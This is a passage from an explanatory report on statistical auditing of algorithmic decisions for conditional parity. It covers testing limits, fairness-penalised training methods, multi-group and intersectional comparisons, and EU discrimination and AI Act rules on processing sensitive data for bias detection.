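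The average gap between groups also depends on how the auditor weights the levels of a conditioning factor. Ghassemi and colleagues describe a lender with ten times as many female applicants as male ones, where most women have high incomes and most men have low incomes. The lender treats high-earning women and men alike but approves low-earning women more often than low-earning men. Suppose that 10% of women and 80% of men have low incomes, and that the approval gap among low earners is 20 percentage points. Weighting each income level by its share of all applicants gives an average gap of 3.3 points, although four in five men face the full 20. Weighting each level by the average of its share among women and its share among men gives 9 points, and weighting both levels equally gives 10.

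An auditor should publish the direction and size of the gap in every stratum large enough to measure. In *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025) make the related point that, when many groups are compared, the largest difference depends only on the two extremes, whereas inequality measures such as the Gini index use every value.

### Why no test works for every continuous factor

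Conditional parity is a form of what statisticians call conditional independence, which means that once the legitimate factors are known, the decision carries no further information about the group. Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that there is no general test for this when the factors are continuous.

A valid test at the 5% level raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time when conditional independence holds, whatever the distribution of the data. Its power is the chance that it detects a real violation. Shah and Peters proved that a test which is valid for all continuous distributions has a power of at most 5% against every violation, so it does no better than an auditor who ignores the data and raises the alarm at random 5% of the time. This is true for every sample size, so more data does not help.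 The result also covers yes-or-no decisions and a small number of groups, because only the conditioning factor has to be continuous.

The proof encodes one variable in the digits of another. Suppose a clinic openly favours group A among patients with similar blood pressure. A second population has almost identical data, except that the tenth decimal place of the blood pressure is always 0 for group A and always 1 for group B. No patient in group A then has exactly the same blood pressure as anyone in group B, so blood pressure determines the group and conditional parity holds trivially. Because the data are almost identical, a test that usually flags the first population would usually flag the second too, falsely. A valid test therefore cannot usually flag either.

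Real blood pressure readings don't work like this, but a test can't rule out the possibility unless someone assumes they don't. The problem doesn't arise with two or three strata, because the auditor can run an ordinary test in each and combine the results.

Yes-or-no factors cause the same difficulty if there are enough of them. Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2021), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, showed that the difficulty depends on how often two people share the same values, not on whether the factors are continuous. Thirty illnesses, each affecting half of the patients independently, would make about a billion strata. The chance that at least two of 10,000 patients matched would be under 5%.

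### Assumptions that make testing possible

The most natural assumption is smoothness: similar patients have similar chances of being flagged and of belonging to each group. An auditor can then put patients with similar blood pressure into one bin and treat them as identical. In a local permutation test, the auditor shuffles the group labels within each bin many times and recalculates the disparity after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a disparity at least as large as the observed one.

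Wide bins can cause false alarms. Suppose a clinic flags everyone whose systolic blood pressure is 140 or more, and a bin runs from 135 to 145. If 60% of group A's patients in the bin are at or above 140, compared with 40% of group B's, the auditor finds a 20-point gap even though the clinic applies the same rule to everyone. Thresholds are common in medicine, and smoothness fails at them. Narrow bins reduce this error but leave fewer patients in each, so the test misses more real violations. Kim and colleagues found that larger samples require finer bins, because more data makes a small bias easier to mistake for a violation. Their partial solution is to shuffle within fine bins but calculate the disparity over coarser ones.

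Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) let the data determine the bins in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*. The earlier method suggests a number of bins that grows roughly as n^(2/5), which is about 40 for 10,000 patients. Chen and colleagues showed that an auditor can instead divide these patients into as many as 5,000 pairs of neighbours and, under smoothness assumptions, lose at most a constant factor of statistical power.

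The hospital could sort its patients by blood pressure, pair each with the next, and look at the pairs with one patient from each group and only one flagged patient. If the model satisfies conditional parity, the flagged patient should come from group A about half the time. But gaps in opposite directions cancel here too. Chen and colleagues also describe a statistic that adds up the sizes of the bins' disparities, regardless of direction. This avoids cancellation but needs bins of more than two people, because swapping the labels in a pair only reverses the direction of the disparity, so every shuffle gives the same total.

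Shah and Peters proposed a different assumption, that the auditor can predict both the decision and the group reasonably well from the factors. Their generalised covariance measure multiplies what the two predictions leave unexplained for each patient i:

R_i = (D_i − predicted D_i) × (A_i − predicted A_i)

D_i is 1 if the model flags the patient, and A_i is 1 if the patient belongs to group A. Under conditional parity, the average of R_i should be close to zero. The test is reliable in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. Many standard regression methods can achieve this rate, even with many factors, if only a few of them matter. For the two-stratum table above, however, the average of R_i is zero because the measure weights the gaps in the same way as the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test.

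Ritov and colleagues proposed a kernel-based test for conditional parity. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two values are. Kernel tests compare how similar the outputs are within each group and between the groups:

discrepancy = average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If the kernel scores 1 for two identical decisions and 0 for different ones, the discrepancy is 2(r_A − r_B)². In the table above, it is 0.18 in the high stratum and 0.02 in the low one. Neither value can be negative, so they add up instead of cancelling. With other kernels, the same approach compares whole distributions of risk estimates.

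A kernel test can condition on a continuous factor by giving more weight to patients with similar values. The auditor then has to choose how quickly that weight falls with distance, which is much like choosing the width of a bin. Kernel tests are also subject to Shah and Peters's theorem. The claim for one well-known version is only that the false-alarm rate approaches the intended level for each distribution as the sample grows. At any given sample size, the rate could still be much too high for some distributions.

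### Fewer strata, at a price

The simplest remedy is to merge strata. If the hospital counts illnesses instead of listing them, 1,024 strata become 11. But this puts patients who have only mild asthma in the same stratum as patients who have only heart failure. If heart failure is more common in group A, a fair model will flag a larger share of group A's patients in that stratum, and the hospital will have to explain a gap caused by merging the strata.

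Matching on a propensity score reduces all the factors to one number, the probability that a person with those factors belongs to group A:

e(l) = P(A = a | L = l)

Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin showed in 1983 that among people with the same score, the factors have the same distribution in both groups. The auditor can therefore compare patients who have different illnesses but the same score. Overlap is poor where scores are near 0 or 1. But equal scores balance the groups only on average. In the two-stratum table, each stratum is half group A and half group B, so every patient has a score of 0.5. The auditor would compare all 200 patients in each group, find that the model flagged 22.5% of both, and miss the 30-point gap among the sickest.

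Matching on estimated risk, as in risk-adjusted regression, groups patients by something that matters to the clinic. But it needs a reliable record of the outcome, and it treats patients with different illnesses as alike if their estimated risk is the same. The result is also harder to use in a court that examines each factor separately, as in Danfoss, because a single score does not show which factor accounts for a gap.

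### Training with a penalty: FairBiT and FairLeap

Ghassemi and colleagues wanted to enforce conditional parity during training without building a separate model for each stratum. They add a penalty to the usual training objective:

prediction error + λ × conditional disparity

A larger λ puts more emphasis on parity. Disparity is measured with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount that values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. For yes-or-no decisions, this is the gap in rates. For risk estimates, it also detects differences that averages miss. In the earlier example, where both groups' estimates averaged 8% but only group A's varied, the distance is 2.4 points, because six in ten of group A's estimates would have to move by 2 points and the rest by 3 to match group B's.

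FairLeap calculates this distance in each stratum and averages the results, using any of the three sets of weights from the lending example. FairBiT instead matches the two groups' joint distributions of factors and outputs, and heavily penalizes matches between people from different strata.

FairBiT's measure is a doubtful guide to conditional parity because, if the groups differ in comorbidity, some people have to be matched across strata however large the penalty. In the hospital's original model, high comorbidity affects 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so 30% of group A must be matched with low-comorbidity patients, whose flagging rate is 50 points lower. Ghassemi and colleagues subtract the penalty for crossing strata, but the remaining difference in outputs is 0.3 × 50 = 15 points, the same as the model's plain parity gap. FairLeap's measure is zero, as it should be for a model that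 satisfies conditional parity exactly.

The team tested both methods on four American or international datasets, averaging ten runs for each setting.

| Dataset | Size | Prediction | Groups | Legitimate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,000 sampled from 48,842 people | Income above $50,000 | Sex | Occupation |
| Drug | 1,885 people | Whether a person has ever used cannabis | Gender | Education |
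| Law School | 21,027 students | First-year grades | Gender | Admission test score, in tenths |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 communities | Violent crime rate | Share of Black residents | Median income, in tenths |

The Drug results were the most encouraging. In the table, a higher AUROC means better predictions, and lower disparities are better. The last column weights each education level by the number of people in it.

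| Model for the Drug data | AUROC | FairBiT's measure | Average distance within education levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.85 | 0.082 | 6.35 |
| FairBiT, second-strongest penalty | 0.84 | 0.013 | 1.42 |
| FairBiT, strongest penalty | 0.81 | 0.002 | 0.36 |
| FairLeap, moderate penalty | 0.83 | 0.037 | 1.89 |
| Education as the only input | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.00 |

FairBiT cut the average distance by 78% with almost no loss of accuracy, and did better than FairLeap even on the kind of measure FairLeap uses. Using education alone achieved parity but made the predictions nearly useless. On the Adult data, FairBiT's strongest penalty reduced its measure from 0.080 to 0.035, while the AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80.

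The Law School results show that a developer who relies only on FairBiT's measure can make conditional parity worse. When the team raised the penalty from the third-strongest setting to the second-strongest, the measure improved from 0.018 to 0.004, but the average distance between men and women with similar test scores rose from 3.60 to 5.36.

Both methods generally gave better combinations of accuracy and parity than the alternatives, including DCFR, an earlier method built for conditional parity. DCFR penalises a model when its internal representation of a person reveals more about their group than the legitimate factors do. Ghassemi and colleagues proved that this penalty can be tiny even when the disparity is large, particularly if one group is small.

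However, none of these experiments had more than about ten strata. During training, each batch of 128 to 1,024 records had to contain at least one record from every level of the factor. With 1,024 strata, even the largest batch would have room for only one person per stratum, and a comparison needs at least two. FairBiT was also slow. It took about two hours to train a model on the Law School data, while the other methods took less than ten minutes.

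Newer methods relax plain parity instead. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (Charpentier, Denis and colleagues, 2026) enforces parity only at chosen thresholds or quantiles, which would suit a clinic that acts only at the 7.5% and 20% thresholds. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) equalises average predictions when the protected characteristic is continuous or has several dimensions. Neither method conditions on legitimate factors, and a hospital that applied one separately in every stratum would again have too little data.

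### Choosing factors until the gap disappears

Ten candidate factors can be combined in 1,024 ways, from none to all ten. A developer who wants to pass a test of conditional parity can try every combination and publish only the result that shows the smallest difference between groups.

The easiest way to make the gap between groups vanish is to add factors closely related to the protected characteristic. Suppose most of group B attends two clinics that order few blood tests, and the model gives low estimates to patients without test results. If the developer adds the clinic to L, the gap may vanish because each patient is now compared mainly with others at the same clinic.

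A developer can also pass the test without explaining any of the gap. Suppose a model flags 25% of 1,000 patients in group A and 20% of 1,000 in group B. The difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.007. The developer then adds factors until half of the patients in each group have no match in the other group and drop out of the comparison. If the gap among the remaining patients is still 5 points, the p-value rises to about 0.06 because the sample is smaller, and the developer can report "no significant disparity" for the same model.

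To prevent this, the developer could fix the analysis before seeing the results, as researchers do when they register a clinical trial. The plan would list the legitimate factors and the reason for each, the boundaries of any bins, the weights and the statistical test. It would also specify how to treat patients without a counterpart and how large a gap the hospital would tolerate. The developer should pass only if the whole margin of error lies within that tolerance, so that a small sample counts against the developer instead of in its favour. A claimant's expert should also follow a plan, because they could otherwise search the strata for a gap that arose by chance.

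A regulator could go further and set the list of factors itself. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* notes that the permitted factors may vary with the type of cover, so insurance would need several lists. Developers would still need to be able to add an overlooked factor, provided they published the results with and without it.

Choosing the conditioning factors in advance stops a developer from picking them because they hide a gap, but it does not make them legitimate. DUO's profile discriminated even though DUO had chosen education, distance and age before it checked any students.

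## What changes when the protected characteristic is not binary?

Conditional parity requires the model to flag every group at the same rate within each stratum, whether there are two ethnic groups or six. But with more than two groups, the auditor can choose among several gaps in flag rates between groups, and a failure can go unnoticed depending on which gap the auditor chooses.

### Which groups should an auditor compare?

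An auditor can compare every pair of groups, each group with everyone else, or each group with the whole population. Researchers use all three. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares each group with everyone else, and *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (Yang, Huang and Chang, 2025) compares each group with the whole population.

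The altered version of the hospital's model flags 60% of group A's 500 high-comorbidity patients and 50% of group B's 200. Suppose it also flags 25% of 200 equally ill patients from a third group, C.

| Group | Patients | Flagged | Everyone else flagged | Gap from everyone else | Gap from all 900 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 60% | 37.5% | +22.5 points | +10 points |
| B | 200 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
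| C | 200 | 25% | 57.1% | −32.1 points | −25 points |

Comparing group B with everyone else shows no gap, although the model flags patients in group B 10 percentage points less often than equally ill patients in group A. Group C's low rate brings the average for everyone else down to group B's rate. Comparing the groups in pairs shows gaps of 10 points between A and B, 25 between B and C, and 35 between A and C.

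If every group passes, the three methods agree, because each group's rate must then equal the overall rate. When a group fails, they give different sizes. Let q be a group's share of the stratum, r_g its flagging rate, r_rest the rate for everyone else and r the overall rate. Since r = q r_g + (1 − q) r_rest:

r_g − r = (1 − q)(r_g − r_rest)

If a group makes up 90% of the patients, its gap from the population as a whole is only a tenth of its gap from the other patients.

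Pairwise comparison is the most informative method but needs the most tests. Six groups make 15 pairs, and testing each pair in 1,024 strata takes 15,360 comparisons. Even if every stratum were large enough to test and the model were perfectly fair, about 768 comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor could require a p-value under about 0.000003 for each comparison, but few strata would contain enough patients to produce a p-value that low.

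Whom a patient is compared with depends on the type of legal claim. The directives define indirect discrimination as a particular disadvantage "compared with other persons". Read literally, this means everyone else, and a patient from group B could not show a disadvantage on that comparison. In a direct discrimination claim, the same patient could point to an equally ill patient in group A, and the hospital would struggle to defend itself by showing that it had treated group C even worse. The safest course for an auditor is to publish the rate and the number of patients for every group in every stratum, so that a court can make whichever comparison it needs.

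### Several groups and several outcomes

Many decisions have more than two possible results, too. A clinic might offer an urgent appointment, a routine one or none. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend conditional parity to such cases. For every decision k, every stratum l and every pair of groups a and b:

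P(D = k | L = l, A = a) = P(D = k | L = l, A = b)

Suppose that, among equally ill patients, the clinic gives 30% of group A urgent appointments and 30% routine ones, but gives 10% of group B urgent appointments and 50% routine ones. If we count only whether patients got an appointment, the rate is 60% in both groups. Under the new definition, there is a 20-point gap in urgent appointments.

Grazioso and colleagues report the largest gap across all decisions, strata and pairs of groups. They link this worst-case measure to John Rawls's principle that we should judge a system's justice by how it treats the worst off. The connection is loose because a clinic could shrink its largest gap by treating the best-off group worse, without helping anyone.

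They tested what happens when an auditor merges two of three outcomes and compares them with the third. For the Adult census data, they defined the three outcomes by income and education, used sex as the protected characteristic, and conditioned only on whether a person was born in the United States. For data on university students, the outcomes were dropping out, still being enrolled and graduating. They compared four groups of students defined by gender and international status, and conditioned on whether a student had moved away from home to study.

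The table gives the largest conditional gap in percentage points. The team either merged the outcomes after a three-outcome model made its predictions or trained a separate yes-or-no model for each outcome.

| Outcome compared with the other two | Merged after prediction | Separate yes-or-no model | All three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: low income, less education | 8 | 5 | 33 |
| Adult: low income, more education | 33 | 35 | 33 |
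| Adult: high income | 29 | 27 | 33 |
| Students: dropped out | 59 | 56 | 71 |
| Students: still enrolled | 42 | 32 | 71 |
| Students: graduated | 58 | 67 | 71 |

An auditor who looked only at the first outcome in the Adult data would have reported an 8-point gap and missed a 33-point gap.

However, merging outcomes causes less of the problem than Grazioso and colleagues suggest. Combining the other two outcomes does not change how often the model predicts the first. An auditor who tested all three outcomes and took the largest gap in each round of testing would get exactly the figure in the last column. The auditor loses information by reporting only one outcome or by training a different model for the audit.

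Chance probably also explains much of the 71-point gap. International men made up 0.68% of the 4,424 students in the dataset, or about 30 people. The team averaged the results of ten rounds of testing, each with about three of these men, who were then divided by whether they had moved. If a stratum contains only one man, whatever outcome the model predicts for him has a rate of 100%. Even a fair model would then show a huge gap, and a worst-case measure reports the largest gap.

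Grazioso and colleagues did not measure how much merging groups distorts the differences between them. They compared at most four groups, and they reduced race in the Adult data to white and non-white. In the hospital example, merging groups B and C gives a flagging rate of 37.5%, which is 22.5 percentage points below group A's. This gap overstates group B's disadvantage and understates group C's.

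### Age and other continuous characteristics

Age has no natural groups, so auditors usually sort people into bands. Suppose an employer uses a model to shortlist equally qualified applicants, whose ages are spread evenly from 25 to 65. The shortlisting rate falls steadily from 50% at 25 to 10% at 65. With two bands divided at 45, the auditor finds average rates of 40% and 20%, half of the real 40-point difference. With k equal bands, the largest gap is:

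40 × (1 − 1/k) points

Four bands would show 30 points. More bands come closer to the truth, but each contains fewer applicants.

Bands can also hide a disparity completely. If the shortlisting rate rises from 20% at age 25 to 40% at 45, then falls back to 20% at 65, both bands average 30% and the gap between them is zero. The employer would pass the audit despite shortlisting its youngest and oldest applicants half as often as those in the middle. A developer who can choose the boundary can look for one that hides the disparity.

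*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* avoids bands by measuring how much the average prediction varies with the characteristic:

DPVar = Var(E[S | A])

Here S is the prediction and A is the exact age. A second model learns the average prediction at each age, and DPVar is the variance of these averages across the population. It is zero only if the average is the same at every age. The square root of DPVar, in percentage points, is about 11.5 for the steadily falling rate and about 5.8 for the rate that peaks at 45, although comparing two age bands showed no gap in the second case.

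During training, the developer adds DPVar to the prediction error as a penalty. The second model has to be trained throughout, because the curve changes whenever the main model does. The researchers tested the method on data from 1,994 American communities, using a profile of ten continuous characteristics, including the shares of residents in different age and ethnic groups. An older method that estimates the curve on a grid would have needed about 3.6 trillion points for this profile. Both versions of the new method were among the best at combining accuracy with parity over most of the range tested.

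DPVar can be low even when a small group is treated very differently. If an employer shortlists 10% of the oldest 2% of applicants and 40% of everyone else, the square root of DPVar is only 4.2 points. DPVar also measures only differences between group averages.

### Groups defined by two or more characteristics

An intersectional group, such as women of one ethnic origin, combines characteristics. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and three age bands make 36 such groups and 630 pairs of groups. With 1,024 strata, there would be 36,864 combinations of group and stratum, so in a dataset of 10,000 patients more than two thirds of the combinations would contain no patients.

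Testing each characteristic separately is much easier but can miss serious disparities. Suppose that among equally ill patients, a model flags 60% of women in ethnic group A and of men in ethnic group B, but only 40% of men in group A and of women in group B. If the four subgroups are the same size, the model flags 50% of women, men, group A and group B. It therefore passes separate tests for sex and ethnic origin, although its flagging rate is 20 percentage points lower for women in group B than for women in group A.

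In 2018 Michael Kearns, Seth Neel, Aaron Roth and Zhiwei Steven Wu called this "fairness gerrymandering", after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get a desired result. They required parity for every subgroup in a large class, such as all combinations of the protected characteristics. Because small subgroups give unreliable rates, they weighted each subgroup's disparity by its share of the population:

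weighted disparity = share of population × |subgroup's rate − overall rate|

Weighting disparities by group size makes statistical sense, but it gives the least weight to the smallest minorities. A 40-point disparity for 1% of patients counts the same as a 0.8-point disparity for half of them.

The weighting can also hide a disparity between large groups. Suppose 50 subgroups of women and 50 of men each contain 1% of the patients, and the model flags 40% of every female subgroup and 60% of every male one. No subgroup then has a weighted disparity above 0.1 points, although the gap between women and men is 20 points. Yang and colleagues are right that fairness for every intersectional group ensures fairness for each characteristic, but an auditor can rely on this only if the subgroups' rates are equal or very close.

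Kim and colleagues therefore control both at once. They choose a list of groups that includes each characteristic on its own, each pair of characteristics, and any full combination above a minimum size. They then penalise the model if its predictions reveal which of these groups a person belongs to.

Checking every group separately would take a long time, so the "doubly regressing" method trains a single adversary against the model. The adversary searches for the function of the predictions and the weighted mixture of group memberships that match each other best. If even the best match is poor, no group on the list can have a large disparity. The method's name refers to the adversary adjusting both sides of the match.

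The hardest of the four datasets again described the American communities, but with 18 yes-or-no characteristics. These allow 262,144 combinations, of which 1,180 occurred, and all but five of those contained at most 1% of the communities. Here the method balanced accuracy and fairness better than a method that considered only single characteristics. It also did better than the method of Kearns and his colleagues on fairness for each characteristic. On two datasets with few tiny groups, it performed about as well as those two methods.

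Having many groups is less of a problem than having a small one. Kim and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the measured disparity that grows only slowly with the number of groups, but becomes about ten times larger if the smallest group shrinks to a hundredth of its size. They accept that their method cannot guarantee fairness for very small groups. The method also does not condition on legitimate factors, and doing so would make every group smaller.

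### Combined grounds in EU law

The Court of Justice has been reluctant to recognise a disadvantage that appears only when two characteristics are combined. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, entered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009, when he was 63. His pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered the civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, so he could not have met this condition.

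In *Parris* (C-443/15), decided in November 2016, the Court found no discrimination based on either sexual orientation or age. It then held that combining the two grounds does not create a new category of discrimination when the claimant has not established discrimination on either ground alone. Advocate General Kokott had argued that the Court should consider the combined effect of the two grounds.

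The ruling in *Parris* is hard to defend on the facts. An older heterosexual colleague could have married before 60, and a younger gay colleague could still enter a civil partnership in time. Only gay employees who had turned 60 before the law changed could never qualify. An auditor who tested each combination of age and sexual orientation separately would have found the problem, but under *Parris* that finding would not be enough to establish discrimination.

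Intersectional figures may still help a claimant who relies on one ground. In the gerrymandering example, a woman in group B could compare herself with an equally ill woman in group A and claim direct discrimination based on ethnic origin. She would argue that her ethnic origin was a reason for their different treatment, even though the model treats men in group B better than men in group A. This seems compatible with *Parris*, because she would be trying to prove discrimination on a single ground.

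On pay, the EU legislature has gone further than the Court. The Pay Transparency Directive defines discrimination to include intersectional discrimination, meaning discrimination based on sex combined with a ground protected by either of the 2000 directives. But it does not require employers to collect data on any ground except sex.

Comparing only the average pay of men and women can hide a gap that affects some of the women. Suppose 100 men and 100 women do equal work. All the men and 80 of the women earn €40,000, while the other 20 women, who are from an ethnic minority, earn €34,000. Women earn 3% less than men on average, which is below the 5% that can trigger a joint pay assessment, but the minority women earn 15% less than men.

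### When nobody has recorded ethnic origin

Many EU states do not routinely record ethnic origin. Official statistics in France and Germany, for example, rely mainly on nationality, country of birth and parents' origins. These are imperfect substitutes in a legal case because the Court held in Jyske Finans that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. Without better data, an auditor cannot calculate conditional parity for ethnic groups.

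The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is another obstacle, because it prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, sexual orientation and health, but not sex or age. An audit of a heart clinic could therefore need two of them, ethnic origin to define the groups and health data on comorbidity to define the strata, though the hospital will already have the comorbidity data.

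Asking for consent does not always solve the problem. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) explain in *Co-designing for Compliance* that job applicants may feel unable to refuse an employer, so their consent is unlikely to count as freely given. The researchers worked with the recruitment platform InfoJobs to design a system in which an independent third party asks applicants for the data only after they have learned the result of their application.

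The system uses multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a figure together without showing each other their data. In the simplest form, a computer splits each answer into two random-looking numbers. If 1 means that an applicant belongs to group B, one organisation might receive 7 and the other −6. Neither organisation can work out the answer from its own number, but if each adds up all the numbers it received, the sum of their two totals is the number of applicants from group B.

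This protects privacy but cannot make people answer. He and colleagues warn that low trust may produce small and unrepresentative samples, and users wanted the system to show when there were too few candidates to draw a conclusion. If applicants from a badly treated group are less willing to respond, the audit will have the least data on the group where data matters most.

### Article 4a of the AI Act

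The EU has since given organisations another legal basis for using sensitive data. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The regulation's preamble calls the detection and correction of bias a "substantial public interest", which is one of the GDPR's grounds for processing special categories of data.

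Article 4a lets providers, who develop a high-risk system or market it under their own name, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Act previously gave only these providers this permission, but Article 4a extends it to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For these newly included groups, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A hospital that buys its heart model from a developer can now rely on Article 4a to check how the model treats its own patients.

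The amended text, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
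4. No other party receives or accesses the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The EU's data protection bodies recommended in January 2026 that such processing remain allowed only where strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed a weaker necessity test, but that the Council and the Parliament insisted on the stricter one.

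Some of these conditions are hard to reconcile with a conditional audit. Ten illnesses combined with age, sex and ethnic origin could identify a patient even without a name, and the smallest strata carry the greatest privacy risk but provide the least information about the model. A hospital might struggle to show that such a detailed breakdown is strictly necessary. The fourth condition makes it difficult to give the records to an outside auditor, and the fifth means the records may no longer exist when a patient sues. The hospital should therefore keep the rates and numbers for each group, provided they are too coarse to identify anyone.

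Article 4a also permits only the use of data. It does not create an exception to the Racial Equality Directive, so a hospital could not cite it to justify separate risk thresholds for different ethnic groups.

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10* gives the amended wording). Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias.

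The Regulation postponed these duties. For stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices such as a heart-risk model, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Cuatrecasas adds that a system lawfully on the market by the relevant date generally need not meet the new duties unless its design later changes significantly. Article 4a is meant to apply earlier, so that providers can prepare.

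The AI Act does not specify a fairness metric, which groups to compare or which factors to condition on. Grazioso and colleagues warn that a provider could formally satisfy the duty to examine bias with a yes-or-no assessment. So a provider could compare white patients with everyone else, document the result for the Act, and still face a discrimination claim from a patient in group C.
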